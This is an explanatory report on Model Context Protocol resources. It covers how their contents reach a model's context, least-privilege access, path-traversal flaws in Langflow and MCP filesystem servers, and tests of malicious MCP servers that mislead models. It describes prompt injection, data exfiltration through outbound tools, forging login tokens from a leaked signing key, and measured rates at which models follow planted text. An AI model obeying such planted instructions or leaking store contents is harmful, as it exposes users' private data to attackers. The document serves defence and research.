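# Readable resources in AI agent tool protocols: data exposure and least-privilege access to sensitive stores

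## What a readable resource is and how its contents reach a model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol for connecting AI applications to outside data and functions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in November 2024. A developer who wants an assistant to search a mailbox or query a database can write one program that works with any application supporting the protocol, instead of a separate connector for each assistant. Adoption has been fast, with close to half a billion downloads a month of the project's main software libraries, according to its July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

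Much of the interest in MCP comes from its use in AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, calling functions and reading the results until they finish a task. Security work on agents tends to start with actions such as deleting a file, sending an email or spending money. Reading is also risky, though less obviously, because everything a model reads enters its context (all the text and other data it receives when producing its next output). Text in the context can change what the model does next or end up in a message to somebody else. This matters most for sensitive stores, which are file trees, databases, mailboxes and other collections whose disclosure would cause harm.

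### Hosts, clients and servers

Suppose a developer has connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a project's files, the company's customer database and a Gmail account. Claude Code is the host, the AI application that the user runs and that holds the conversation. Each connection goes to a server, a program that offers data and functions to the host and holds the credentials for the system behind it. A server may run on the developer's machine or on the internet. The host reaches each server through a separate client, a component inside the host that communicates only with that server.

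Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the specification, sets out this division. One of its design principles is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host, and a server receives only what the host sends it. So the file server in the example can't query the customer database or see the mailbox.

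This isolation is limited because the host also combines the context from all its clients. Rows from the database and a file from the project can end up side by side in front of one model that can call functions on all the connected servers. Exposure therefore depends on the session's readable stores, which are all the stores whose contents any connected server can bring into the context. If the servers can reach the sets of stores F, D and M, the session's readable stores are F ∪ D ∪ M. Connecting a fourth server for one small job enlarges that set for everything else in the session.

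MCP servers offer three kinds of features, called primitives. Tools are functions that the model decides to call. Resources are data that a server makes readable at an address, or URI, and the application decides when to read them. Prompts are prewritten templates that the user invokes, in Claude Code by typing a slash command. Model Context Protocol's *Server Features* (2024), from the protocol's first revision, sets out this split between model, application and user in a table.

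### One resource, from the list to the context

Take a file of meeting notes in the project, `renewal.md`. The host first has to learn that the file exists. It sends the server a `resources/list` request and gets back a catalogue, in which each entry has a URI and a name and perhaps a title, a description, a file type and a size, but no contents. Under the Model Context Protocol specification the catalogue may differ from caller to caller, so that a server returns only what the caller's scopes permit. (A scope is a named permission attached to an access token, which limits what its holder may do or read.)

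A server with thousands of files can publish a resource template instead of listing each one. The template is a URI with a blank in it, such as `file:///project/{path}`, which the host fills in to get a concrete address. Hosts fetch templates with a separate request, `resources/templates/list`.

Anyone trying to work out what a server exposes needs to know about that second request. The example server in Model Context Protocol's *Resources*, part of the documentation for the official TypeScript library, lists a configuration entry, a usage report and two team rosters. It also has a template for user profiles. The profiles aren't in the resource list, but a client that knows a user's number can read that user's profile. A short list is therefore weak evidence that a server can read little. A reviewer also has to check the templates and which values the server accepts in them.

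To get the notes, the client sends `resources/read`. The messages below follow the format in Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), the page for the 2026-07-28 revision of the specification. The file is invented, and the example leaves out the metadata that every real request has to carry. The request comes first, then the server's response:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "resources/read",
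  "params": { "uri": "file:///project/notes/renewal.md" }
}
```

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "contents": [
      {
        "uri": "file:///project/notes/renewal.md",
        "mimeType": "text/markdown",
        "text": "Renewal call: Harlow Ltd will settle for 12% off."
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 60000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
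```

The text arrives in `contents`, which is an array because one read can return several items. For example, if the address points to a directory, the server may return the contents of several files. Images and other binary data arrive as encoded strings.

The last two fields concern caching. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat the result as fresh (here, one minute), and `cacheScope` marks whether different users may share a cached copy. The word "private" is slightly misleading, because it means only that a cached copy belongs to one authorization context. The client can ignore even this hint, and the hint doesn't limit what the model does with the text.

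The Model Context Protocol architecture overview states that MCP does not govern how applications use language models or manage the context they receive. The host now holds a sentence about a discount and can show it in a side panel, summarise it or, most commonly, put the full text into the next request to the model, perhaps with the file's name above it. The model receives one long sequence made up of the host's standing instructions, the user's messages, earlier results and the notes. The URI, the file type and the cache setting reach the model only if the host writes them into that sequence.

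### Who decides that a read happens

When resources are "application-controlled", a person, a fixed rule or the model itself may choose which ones the model receives. The Model Context Protocol specification gives examples but requires none of them: an application can let the user pick resources from a list or tree, let the user search and filter them, or include them automatically, based on heuristics or the model's own selection. For security purposes, picking and searching are equivalent, since a person chooses in both cases. Automatic inclusion is better treated as two cases, because a developer's rule and a model's choice go wrong in different ways.

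Documentation for several coding hosts describes how users select resources. In Microsoft's editor VS Code, a Copilot user clicks "Add Context" and then "MCP Resources"; GitHub's *extend copilot chat with mcp* gives the example of GitHub's own server, which offers repository content as a resource. In Visual Studio, the user chooses a resource template from a menu and fills in its arguments to make the resource available in the chat (Microsoft, 2025). In Claude Code, typing @ opens a menu of local files and resources from all connected servers. When the user refers to a resource, Claude Code fetches it and attaches it to the message, according to Anthropic's documentation.

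A heuristic could be anything from attaching whatever document is open to running a similarity search over the whole catalogue. It can also use a resource's annotations, which give the intended audience (user, assistant or both), the date of the last change, and a priority from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the resource is effectively required. The server supplies these annotations, so a host that attaches everything above some priority lets whoever wrote the server decide part of the selection.

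Selection by the model is the easiest to overlook. In a tip on the same documentation page, Anthropic says that Claude Code automatically provides tools to list and read resources whenever a server supports them. The model can use those tools to browse the catalogue and read an entry the user never mentioned. In Claude Code, at least, "the application decides" therefore includes letting the model decide. The user may select one resource and the model another in the same conversation, and the server receives a `resources/read` request of the same form each time.

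Even careful selection by the user gives limited control over what reaches the model, because the user approves an address and its contents can change. A client can subscribe to a resource, receive a notification whenever it changes, and then read it again. If someone attaches a shared document on Monday, the context may contain different text under the same name on Tuesday.

### After the read

Unless the model runs on the user's own machine, the host first sends the context to the company that operates the model. That provider then holds the sentence about Harlow's discount, under whatever retention terms the user or employer has accepted. This is probably fine for most project notes, but it is still a disclosure, and an organisation that holds medical records, for example, may have no right to make it.

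The text then stays in the conversation, which the host sends again at each turn because a language model keeps no memory between requests. A file the agent read an hour ago is still in the context after the user has moved on to something unrelated, unless the host has trimmed or summarised the history. Copies can also be saved to disk. According to Anthropic, when a tool returns more text than Claude Code's limit (25,000 tokens by default, a token being a word or a piece of one), Claude Code saves the result to a file in the session's directory and adds a message with the file's path to the conversation. Anyone tracing where a database's contents have gone would need to check that directory as well.

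Finally, the model can copy the text into a tool call. A model calls a tool by writing out the arguments, which it composes from whatever is in the context. Agents are useful largely because they can do this. Anthropic's suggestions for Claude Code include a request to find the email addresses of ten users in a PostgreSQL database and a request to create Gmail drafts inviting those ten users to a feedback session. The addresses leave the database through one server, pass through the context and enter Gmail through another server, without anyone breaking the isolation between the servers.

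MCP's July 2026 revision builds on the same mechanism. It removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to keep track of something between calls should give the model an identifier, which the model then passes back as an argument. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session state because, according to the Model Context Protocol release post, "the model can see the handle and thread it between tools". The model can pass a customer's address or a password between tools in the same way, because those are also text.

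### Resources and read-only tools

Much of the reading in MCP happens through tools rather than the resource primitive. A tool can run a query and return the rows, and the protocol's designers have described tools from the start as functions that perform actions or retrieve information. The rows enter the context as a tool result instead of an attachment, but like an attached resource, they go to the provider and stay in the conversation, where the model can copy them. A read-only tool lets the model decide when to read, write the query and try again with a broader one, whereas MCP's designers intended the host to choose which resources to read.

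It is hard to say how much data flows through each. According to *MCP tools, resources, prompts*, an article by Chi on the website of the vendor Archestra, most servers in the public catalogues offer only tools, because the getting-started guides for the software libraries all demonstrate tools first. This is a vendor's claim, but it fits how some hosts present MCP. The current VS Code guide to adding servers deals with tools throughout. According to the guide, Copilot selects the relevant tools without the user naming the server, and the tools can access services with the user's permissions.

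This report covers both kinds of reading. "Resource" always means the MCP primitive, and "read-only tool" means a tool that only returns data. Confusing the two can lead to practical mistakes. For example, an administrator might switch off resource attachments in a host and conclude that the customer database is now inaccessible, when a query tool on the same server can still read it.

### Why reads get less scrutiny

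Resources are arguably less worrying than tools that act, because a read has no side effects. It deletes nothing and commits nobody to anything, and the user can repeat it without harm. Hosts already take advantage of this. If a tool's developer marks it with `readOnlyHint`, which declares that the tool changes nothing, Claude Code runs its calls in parallel with other read-only calls and may repeat one after a dropped connection.

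Another advantage of resources is that the application controls them. A confused or manipulated model shouldn't be able to pull in an arbitrary file if a person has to choose files from a menu.

Users also have limited attention. A host that asked for permission before each of a hundred file reads would teach them to click "yes" automatically, so the dialog before the one dangerous write would no longer protect them. It's therefore understandable that the Model Context Protocol introduction to what servers offer suggests approval dialogs, permission settings and activity logs for tools, but introduces resources simply as information that the application can retrieve as context. The specification does include a few security rules for resources, including access controls for sensitive ones.

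Reading a resource has no side effects, so it doesn't threaten the data's integrity, but it can still breach confidentiality. A clerk who looks up a neighbour's medical record leaves the record unchanged and still violates the neighbour's privacy. Database administrators restrict read access to payroll tables for the same reason. When an agent reads sensitive data, the disclosure is wider, because the model provider receives the text and the agent could send it to any tool in the session.

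The argument from application control holds in hosts where the user picks each item. It is much weaker in hosts that give the model its own tools for listing and reading resources, and it doesn't apply to read-only tools.

Text in a resource can also influence what the model does next. Prompt injection, a term the software developer Simon Willison introduced in 2022, refers to text placed in data that the model reads and then follows as if it were an instruction from the user. It works because the user's request and a file's contents arrive in the same sequence, and current models have no fully reliable way to tell which parts they should treat as instructions. An outsider can put such text anywhere they can write and an agent will later read, such as a support ticket, a shared document or an incoming email. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that servers which fetch external content can expose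 them to this risk. Prompt injection weakens much of the side-effects argument, because a read that changes nothing itself can still lead the model to make a tool call that does.

Credentials in the data cause a different problem, because permission to read a store can also give whatever access those credentials allow. Passwords, access tokens and keys turn up in configuration files, logs, old emails and database columns, often unintentionally. The first sample resource in the Model Context Protocol documentation for TypeScript is an application's configuration, which contains only a logging level and a server region. A real configuration file can easily hold the database password as well. If an agent reads that file, anyone who obtains the text can log in to the database and write to it.

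### When a read turns into a leak

Not every read leads to a leak. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. The last condition requires an outbound channel, meaning any function that lets a session send data to people or systems other than the store's intended readers.

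In this attack, someone plants text where the agent will read it, the model follows the instructions in that text and collects private data, and a tool call then sends the data to the attacker. This attack fails if there is no private data worth stealing, no hostile text, or no way to send the data to the attacker.

The example session meets all three conditions, and the Gmail connection meets them by itself if it can send as well as read. A mailbox is full of private data, it accepts messages from any stranger who knows the address, and sending mail provides an outbound channel.

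Reading a resource can send data out, which is easy to miss. To read a resource through a template, a client sends the server an address with the template's blanks filled in. If the address begins with `https`, the specification lets the client fetch the resource directly from the web. When the model fills in the blanks, the request includes whatever it put there. A session with only read-only functions may therefore still send data out, depending on who runs the server that receives the request.

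Willison's conditions concern theft through planted text, but data can also leak without an attacker. A server bug can return one customer's records to another, and a model can mistakenly paste a key into a public bug report.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Applying it in MCP means choosing which servers to connect to a session and which credentials each server holds, since these determine which stores the session can read.

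If the developer in the example only wants to fix a bug, the file server is probably enough. The model may still follow a malicious comment in a project file, but with the customer database and the mailbox disconnected, it can collect far less data and has no email account to send it from. It can still damage the code and read any key left in the project folder. The developer also has to guess in advance what the task needs, which is hard with bugs. After an hour, the developer may find that the bug appears only with a particular customer's data and that the agent needs the database after all.

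## Langflow: a file resource that could read the whole server

Connecting only the servers that a task needs limits exposure only if each server reads no more than it appears to offer. In July 2026, IBM disclosed a flaw that let users read more than that through Langflow, its open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows. Langflow also acts as an MCP server and offers files as resources. A user with an ordinary account could send a `resources/read` request for one of those files and get back a different file from elsewhere on the machine, even one that belonged to another user or to Langflow itself.

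### What the request could read

IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, a bulletin dated 31 July 2026, covers seven flaws. The one in `resources/read` affects Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.3 and is listed as CVE-2026-7646 in the public catalogue of software flaws run by the American non-profit MITRE. In this attack, known as path traversal, the attacker puts an encoded sequence meaning "go up a folder" in the file name, and Langflow follows it out of the folder it was supposed to serve.

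IBM lists four kinds of data that an attacker could read this way:

- documents that other users had uploaded
- the secret with which Langflow signs login tokens
- Langflow's SQLite database
- the environment variables of the Langflow process

SQLite keeps a whole database in one file, so anyone who can read the file can read every table without a database login. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and administrators often put passwords and API keys in them.

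IBM fixed the flaw in version 1.11.0 and offers no workaround for people who can't upgrade. MITRE's CVE record (2026) was published on 5 August. It includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which listed no exploitation at that date.

The attack doesn't require a language model. A host's file menu limits what that host's user can pick, but anyone with an account can send the server an address from a script, so making resources "application-controlled" doesn't protect the server. An agent could also send a malicious address if planted text led the model to fill in a template's blank that way. The attacker would then need some influence over an account holder's session, but no account of their own. Neither IBM nor MITRE describes planted text being used this way against Langflow.

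### From a readable key to somebody else's login

Of the four, the signing secret is probably the most dangerous to lose. After a user logs in, the server issues a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short text that names the user and usually gives an expiry time, followed by a signature. In a common version of the scheme, the signature is

s = HMAC(k, m)

where m is the text, k is the secret, and HMAC is a function whose output nobody can feasibly work out without k. On each later request the server computes HMAC(k, m) again and accepts the token if the result equals s.

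This check proves only that whoever made the token had k. Someone who has read k can write a text naming the administrator, compute the matching signature and present the result as proof that the administrator has logged in. Neither a password nor a second factor prevents this, because the server checks those at login, which the forger skips.

IBM describes this consequence for a related flaw, CVE-2026-7872, in *Path Traversal Vulnerability in File Component Leading to Arbitrary File Read* (2026). Langflow let users upload archives, which can contain symbolic links (folder entries that point to files elsewhere). A user could use such links to read the signing key and then forge tokens "for any user, including administrative users". GCVE's vulnerability database entry *GHSA-ph9w-r52h-28p7* describes another way to read the same key, through the part of Langflow that serves profile pictures.

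The archive flaw affected versions up to 1.10.0, and IBM released the fix in 1.10.1 at the start of July. A server running 1.10.1 would still return the same key through `resources/read`.

The severity score doesn't reflect much of this. CVE-2026-7646 scores 6.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a medium rating. The score combines how easy the attack is with its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. IBM rated the effect on confidentiality as high and the other two as none. The CVSS formula then gives about 3.6 for impact and 2.8 for ease of attack, and the total rounds up to 6.5. If all three effects were high, impact would be about 5.9 and the score would be 8.8. The same bulletin gives that score to CVE-2026-17623, a flaw that lets an ordinary user run commands on the server.

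IBM's rating is defensible, since the request itself only reads, and what an attacker can do with a stolen key depends on the installation. But an administrator who installs updates in order of score would install this one among the last, even though the flaw can lead to an administrator's login. CVE-2026-7872 has the same impact ratings but a higher score, 7.5, only because IBM set the privileges an attacker needs to "none", even though the bulletin describes an authenticated attacker.

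An attacker who used the read-only flaw to forge an administrator token might also be able to take control of the machine. The July bulletin lists another flaw in the same versions, CVE-2026-17625, which allows command execution but requires high privileges. The forged token would plausibly provide them. IBM doesn't describe this combination, and an attacker in those versions had a shorter route through CVE-2026-17623.

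Upgrading fixes the vulnerability, but any key that was already copied will still work. If anyone untrusted had an account on an affected server, the administrator should also replace the signing secret and any passwords and API keys stored in the environment variables or the database.

### The order of checks for a file address

A server that offers files needs to check that each requested file is inside the folder it is meant to serve. It has to do this check after any step that can change which file the address refers to.

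1. Decode the address. A URI can write any character as a percent sign and two digits or letters, so `%2F` means a slash.
2. Make the path absolute, by joining it to the allowed folder (the root) and working out any `..`, which means "the folder above".
3. Resolve symbolic links, so that the path names the real file.
4. Compare that path with the root, one whole component at a time. A component is the name between two slashes.
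5. Open the path that passed the comparison, and never go back to the original address.

In Python this takes a few lines. The example serves a bookshop's staff manuals:

```python
from pathlib import Path
from urllib.parse import unquote

ROOT = Path("/srv/shop/manuals").resolve()

def read_manual(address: str) -> str:
    decoded = unquote(address)             # step 1
    path = (ROOT / decoded).resolve()      # steps 2 and 3
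    if not path.is_relative_to(ROOT):      # step 4
        raise PermissionError("not a manual")
    return path.read_text()                # step 5
```

`resolve()` does steps 2 and 3 together because they affect each other. A `..` after a link to a folder means the folder above the link's target.

Suppose the shop also has a folder of outdated manuals, `/srv/shop/manuals-old`, and that `rota.md` in the manuals folder is a link to the staff rota. Four requests then come out as follows:

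| Address | Real file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `printing%2Fsetup.md` | `/srv/shop/manuals/printing/setup.md` | allowed |
| `printing/../returns.md` | `/srv/shop/manuals/returns.md` | allowed |
| `../manuals-old/returns.md` | `/srv/shop/manuals-old/returns.md` | refused |
| `rota.md` | `/srv/shop/staff/rota.md` | refused |

The second request is odd but harmless, so refusing every address that contains `..` is stricter than necessary. The other rows are enough to reproduce all the mistakes below.

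If a server looks for `../` before decoding the path, a client can avoid detection by encoding the slash, as in the first row. IBM's description fits this kind of mistake, though its bulletin doesn't describe the code. According to *CVE-2026-7646*, a page from the security vendor SentinelOne, Langflow decoded the path but never confirmed that the result was still inside an approved folder, which would mean it skipped step 4 entirely.

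The MCP project publishes a reference filesystem server as a model implementation. It reads files through tools, but the path problem is the same. In *EscapeRoute*, a report for the security company Cymulate, Beber found that the server compared paths as strings and allowed any path that began with the allowed folder's path (CVE-2025-53110, scored 7.3). In the bookshop, `/srv/shop/manuals-old` begins with `/srv/shop/manuals`, so the third request would succeed. The path arrived as a plain tool argument, so it needed no decoding. The server correctly made it absolute but got step 4 wrong.

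Beber reported the flaw on 30 March 2025, and the fix came out on 1 July. Advisories differ on which older release first contained the fix. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists 0.6.3, while *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists 0.6.4. Both list 2025.7.1 as safe.

The same server had a second, subtler bug (CVE-2025-53109). It resolved links and refused any that led outside the allowed area by raising an ordinary program error. The surrounding code caught that error with a handler meant for files that don't exist yet. The handler checked only the folder containing the link, which was allowed, and let the request through. A server can therefore perform its checks in the right order and still leak data if a refusal doesn't end the request.

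In Beber's tests, Claude compared the folder it had just opened with the server's list of allowed folders and said this might be a security vulnerability, but the folder's contents were already in its context.

Version 0.5.8 of sylphxltd/filesystem-mcp, a server written by an outside developer, did steps 3 and 4 in the wrong order. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), it checked the path first, and the function that opened the file then followed links. The fourth request would pass the check because `rota.md` looks like a file in the manuals folder until the link is followed. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5. An attacker needs a suitable link inside the allowed folder, but a downloaded code repository or unpacked archive can contain one.

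Langflow's archive flaw, CVE-2026-7872, is related to this one. Langflow checked the text of the link paths in an archive before writing the links to disk, but the extraction then created real links that pointed outside the folder.

MCP's official Python library includes these checks by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *URI templates and path safety*. It rejects absolute paths and any address that contains a null byte or leads outside its starting folder. It tests the decoded value, and it looks at whole components, so a version range such as `v1.0..v2.0` still works. A rejected address produces the same error as an unknown one, so the caller can't use the errors to find out what exists.

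The documentation calls these defaults a heuristic pre-filter, since the library doesn't know which folder the developer means to serve. For files on disk, it recommends a separate function, `safe_join`, that resolves links and checks the result against a given root. The library's lower-level interface doesn't apply the defaults automatically. It decodes the address while matching it to a template and returns the value unchecked, so a developer who inspects the address only before decoding can easily introduce an encoding flaw.

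The five steps still leave a small gap, because someone who can write to the folder could replace a file with a link between steps 4 and 5. Recent versions of Linux can close this gap by comparing and opening in one operation. The gap is a minor concern if only the administrator can write to the folder.

### What the specification requires

MCP's specification uses MUST for absolute requirements and SHOULD for recommendations that a developer can set aside for a good reason. The first revision, published in November 2024, had four security rules for resources. The March 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the November 2025 revision had the same four, and the July 2026 revision added a fifth, on file paths. The table compares the resource rules with the July 2026 rules for tools (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). A dash means that the list of security considerations has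 no such rule.

| Subject | Resources: Nov 2024, Mar 2025, Nov 2025 | Resources: July 2026 | Tools: July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate what the client sends | MUST | MUST | MUST |
| Sanitize file paths against traversal | – | MUST, for `file://` | – |
| Access controls | SHOULD, if sensitive | SHOULD, if sensitive | MUST |
| Check permissions before operations | SHOULD | SHOULD | – |
| Encode binary data properly | MUST | MUST | – |
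| Limit the rate of requests | – | – | MUST |
| Sanitize what the server returns | – | – | MUST |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | – | – | SHOULD |
| Show the user the inputs before sending | – | – | SHOULD |

The new path rule came almost thirteen months after the fix to the project's own filesystem server and three days before IBM's bulletin. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of differences from the previous revision, doesn't mention the rule.

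It's debatable how much the new rule changes. A server that accepts an address leading out of its folder has arguably failed to "validate all resource URIs", which was a MUST from the start. But that phrase can mean anything from checking the syntax to checking which file the address actually leads to, and the new wording at least names the attack to prevent. The rule only covers resources whose addresses begin with `file://`, though a server can read from disk under any scheme. The Python library's own example serves a folder of manuals under `manuals://` addresses, which the new rule, read literally, doesn't cover.

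The same revision makes safe path handling more important in another way. It deprecates Roots, a feature that let clients tell servers which folders to work in, and suggests passing folders and files in tool parameters, resource addresses or server configuration instead. Paths passed in tool parameters or resource addresses arrive as text in a request.

The biggest difference between resources and tools is in access control. If a server offers the payroll file through a tool, access controls are mandatory, but if it offers the same file as a resource, they are only recommended. It's hard to think of a good reason for a server with several users to leave a sensitive resource open to all of them. The weaker rule might have been meant to allow flexibility, since many resources are public and many servers run on one person's laptop and serve that person's files. But the same is true of many tools,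 and the recommendation for resources already applies only to sensitive ones.

The rule on sanitizing tool output has no equivalent for resources either, although tool results and resource contents both end up in the model's context.

The specification does not enforce these rules, and Langflow released affected versions while the first MUST was in force. An organisation choosing a server learns more from testing it with a few addresses like those in the bookshop example than from its developer's claim that it follows the specification.

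### A second barrier in the operating system

Langflow needed fixes for at least three separate flaws that exposed the same signing key. According to GCVE, the profile-picture fix added two layers of checks. More careful path checks would have prevented each leak, but someone may find a fourth flaw. All three attacks also depended on the process that served files to users having permission to read the key.

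Every process runs under an operating system account, and the system checks that account's permissions when the process opens a file. By then the system has resolved the path to a real file, so encoded characters and links can't disguise it. Suppose the bookshop runs its file server under an account called `manuals`, which can read the manuals folder, and keeps its signing key in a file that only the account `login` can read. If the path check lets through a request for the key, the system still refuses to open the file. Beber recommends least privilege for every application and service, and notes that people often run AI workflows with elevated privileges for convenience.

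Running Langflow under a restricted account would not have been enough, because Langflow has to read the key to sign tokens. The administrator or the developers would have to split the work between a process that handles logins and holds the key and another that serves files under an account without access to the key. If the file process also has to check logins, it can send the checks to the login process, or the developers can use a signature scheme with separate keys for signing and checking.

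The file server must also start without secrets in its environment variables, because a process can always read its own. Splitting up an existing application takes substantial work, so a small team may reasonably decide to upgrade quickly and accept the remaining risk.

The default is worse on a laptop, where a local server normally runs as the user who started it and can open any file that user can, including private keys, saved passwords and every other project. The usual remedy is to run the server in a container, which gives it its own view of the file system. The user can then make the project folder the only part of the laptop's disk that the server can see, and make it read-only if the task allows.

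The restriction holds only if users can't change it. Langflow could start other MCP servers in Docker containers, and it filtered the container options that users supplied. IBM's July bulletin describes a gap in that filter (CVE-2026-17626, scored 8.8) that let a logged-in user attach folders from the host machine to a container and read or change their contents.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, similarly says that the operators of any server should enforce limits somewhere they control and not rely on the calling agent to stay within them. A restricted account limits which files a server can read. Administrators can also restrict the account a server uses to log in to a database, and decide which stores each server can access.

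Operating-system permissions would not have protected other users' documents, the first item on IBM's list. Langflow's users don't have their own operating-system accounts. One process stores and serves everyone's uploads, so its account needs access to all of them, and only the application, not the operating system, can match a request to a user. For shared data of this kind, the foundation advises checking ownership against the caller's identity on every call.

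## Resources that carry instructions or false data: tests across host applications

Langflow returned genuine files, but the wrong ones. A server can also return the resource the user asked for with text in it that misleads the model. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote malicious servers and connected them to real host applications to test how often this works.

Their attacker publishes a useful-looking server and waits for people to install it. Everyone else, including the user and the developers of the host and the model, is honest. By August 2025 more than 16,000 MCP servers were publicly available, most of them from community developers, and the sites listing them had no robust auditing.

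### Descriptions, code and output

Zhao and colleagues divide a server into six components and derive twelve categories of attack, numbered A1 to A12. Three categories cover the description, running code and output of a tool (A4 to A6), and three cover the same parts of a resource (A7 to A9).

A7 covers misleading descriptions. For example, the bookshop's staff might install a server that lists a two-year-old price file as "Official prices (current)", with yesterday's date and the highest priority. MCP has no mechanism for checking a description against the data. A resource can also imitate one from a trusted server, or include an unnecessary request for a phone number.

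A8 covers harmful code that the server runs when it produces a resource. This code is hidden from both the host and the model. While fetching the price list, it could also use the shop's computer to mine cryptocurrency. A subtler version exploits autocompletion, which lets a server suggest values as the user fills in a template. In the paper's example, someone types "wiki" and the server puts a misspelt Wikipedia address at the top of the suggestions.

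A9 covers harmful output. In the paper's example, a resource returns a real system log and adds a note at the end claiming that any security issues in the log have already been resolved. If the user asks whether anything is wrong with the system, the note may bias the model's answer. In another example, a resource passes on an investment firm's recommendations and adds a few stocks the firm never mentioned.

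The inserted stock recommendations contain no instructions. A model that never followed instructions in a document would still repeat them, because the document doesn't show which recommendations are real. Resistance to prompt injection therefore protects against only part of A9.

### How the tests worked

The researchers built one test server for each category, made to resemble a plausible product, and installed and tested each one separately. The hosts were Claude Desktop (Anthropic's chat application), the code editor Cursor, and a simple host built with the open-source framework fast-agent. The models were GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Not every model ran in every host, so they tested ten model-host pairs.

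Each attack ran 15 times per pair, each time in a new conversation. A trial counted as a successful attack if the server achieved its intended effect, such as leaking data or carrying out an unauthorised operation, and neither the host nor the model stopped it.

Harmful tool code (A5), harmful tool output (A6) and harmful resource code (A8) succeeded in every trial. The other two categories in the main experiment varied:

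| Host | Model | Misleading tool description (A4) | Harmful resource output (A9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Desktop | Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 100% |
| fast-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 13.3% |
| fast-agent | GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| fast-agent | o3 | 100% | 0% |
| fast-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 93.3% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | – |
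| Cursor | GPT-4o | 0% | – |
| Cursor | o3 | 100% | – |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.3% | – |
| Average | | 89.3% | 67.8% |

Cursor has no results for resources, presumably because it didn't support them at the time.

The single test server that used resource output succeeded in 61 of 90 trials (67.8%), compared with 100% for the server that used tool output. The whole gap comes from fast-agent, mostly with o3 and Sonnet 4. The two servers also carried different text, so the comparison can't show that models are less influenced by resources than by tool results.

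Misleading resource descriptions (A7) needed a separate test because none of the three hosts let the model choose resources. When the researchers gave five models that choice, the models selected the malicious resource in 66.7% of trials on average. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro selected it every time, Sonnet 4 in 66.7% of trials, and Opus 4 in 53.3%. OpenAI's o3 selected it in only 13.3% and usually chose no resource, citing doubts about authenticity.

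In 2025 this result was hypothetical for those hosts. It is less so for Claude Code, where the model can choose resources itself.

### Why the host matters

The hidden-code attacks worked on every host because none compared what a server did with what it claimed to do. A more cautious model would not prevent these attacks, since the code had already run by the time any text reached the model.

The A8 result reveals little about resources in particular, though, because a local server has the user's permissions from the moment it starts. An attacker whose server is already running doesn't need to wait for somebody to read a resource, and the researchers' test of malicious start-up code also succeeded every time. Running the server in a container or under a restricted account limits the damage in both cases. A remote server's code runs on the provider's machine and can't directly access the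 user's files.

Attacks through harmful tool output succeeded because the hosts put tool results into the context without filtering them, and every model passed the harmful content on to the user.

The effect of resource output depended heavily on how the host presented the text to the model. The test server misled Sonnet 4 in all 15 trials in Claude Desktop but in only two of 15 in fast-agent. Claude Desktop gives the model the resource as a text file, while fast-agent inserts it directly into the user's message. Additional experiments confirmed that this difference in presentation affects how a model interprets the planted text.

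The direction of the effect is surprising, because one might expect a model to obey text in the user's own message more readily. Zhao and colleagues don't explain it. Perhaps a note looks more out of place in a chat message than at the end of a file. Pasting text into the message still isn't a dependable defence, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always failed in fast-agent too.

A host's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, can matter just as much. GPT-4o followed the misleading tool description in every fast-agent trial and in none of the Cursor trials. When the researchers ran fast-agent with Cursor's system prompt, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. But in Cursor, the attack still succeeded every time against o3 and Sonnet 4. The researchers didn't report repeating this prompt swap with resources.

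Later comparisons of hosts also found large differences, though they focused on tools. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) covers seven hosts and four types of attack. In one test, Cursor let the model read two sensitive files and pass their contents on through a hidden parameter, while the user saw only a request to add numbers. Claude Desktop refused to read the files. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) also ranks Claude Desktop among the most secure hosts, but reports that no host blocked every attack.

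Claude Desktop was also the host in which harmful resource output succeeded in all 30 of Zhao and colleagues' trials. Evidently, a host that does well against poisoned tools can still do badly against poisoned resources, although the software may also have changed between the tests.

### Tests on newer models

The models in the 2025 experiment are now old. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, against 25 types of attack, keeping the rest of the agent the same. This makes the models easier to compare, but it doesn't show how a model behaves in Claude Desktop or any other real host.

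Their test environment had 75 tools and seven resources, with no separate results for the resources. Two of the attacks are still similar to A9. One hides instructions in files that the model reads, and the other supplies fabricated validation results to get past a security check, much like the false note in the log. Each attack had five scenarios, each run three times per model.

| Model | Instructions in files | Fabricated validation results |
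|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 46.7% |
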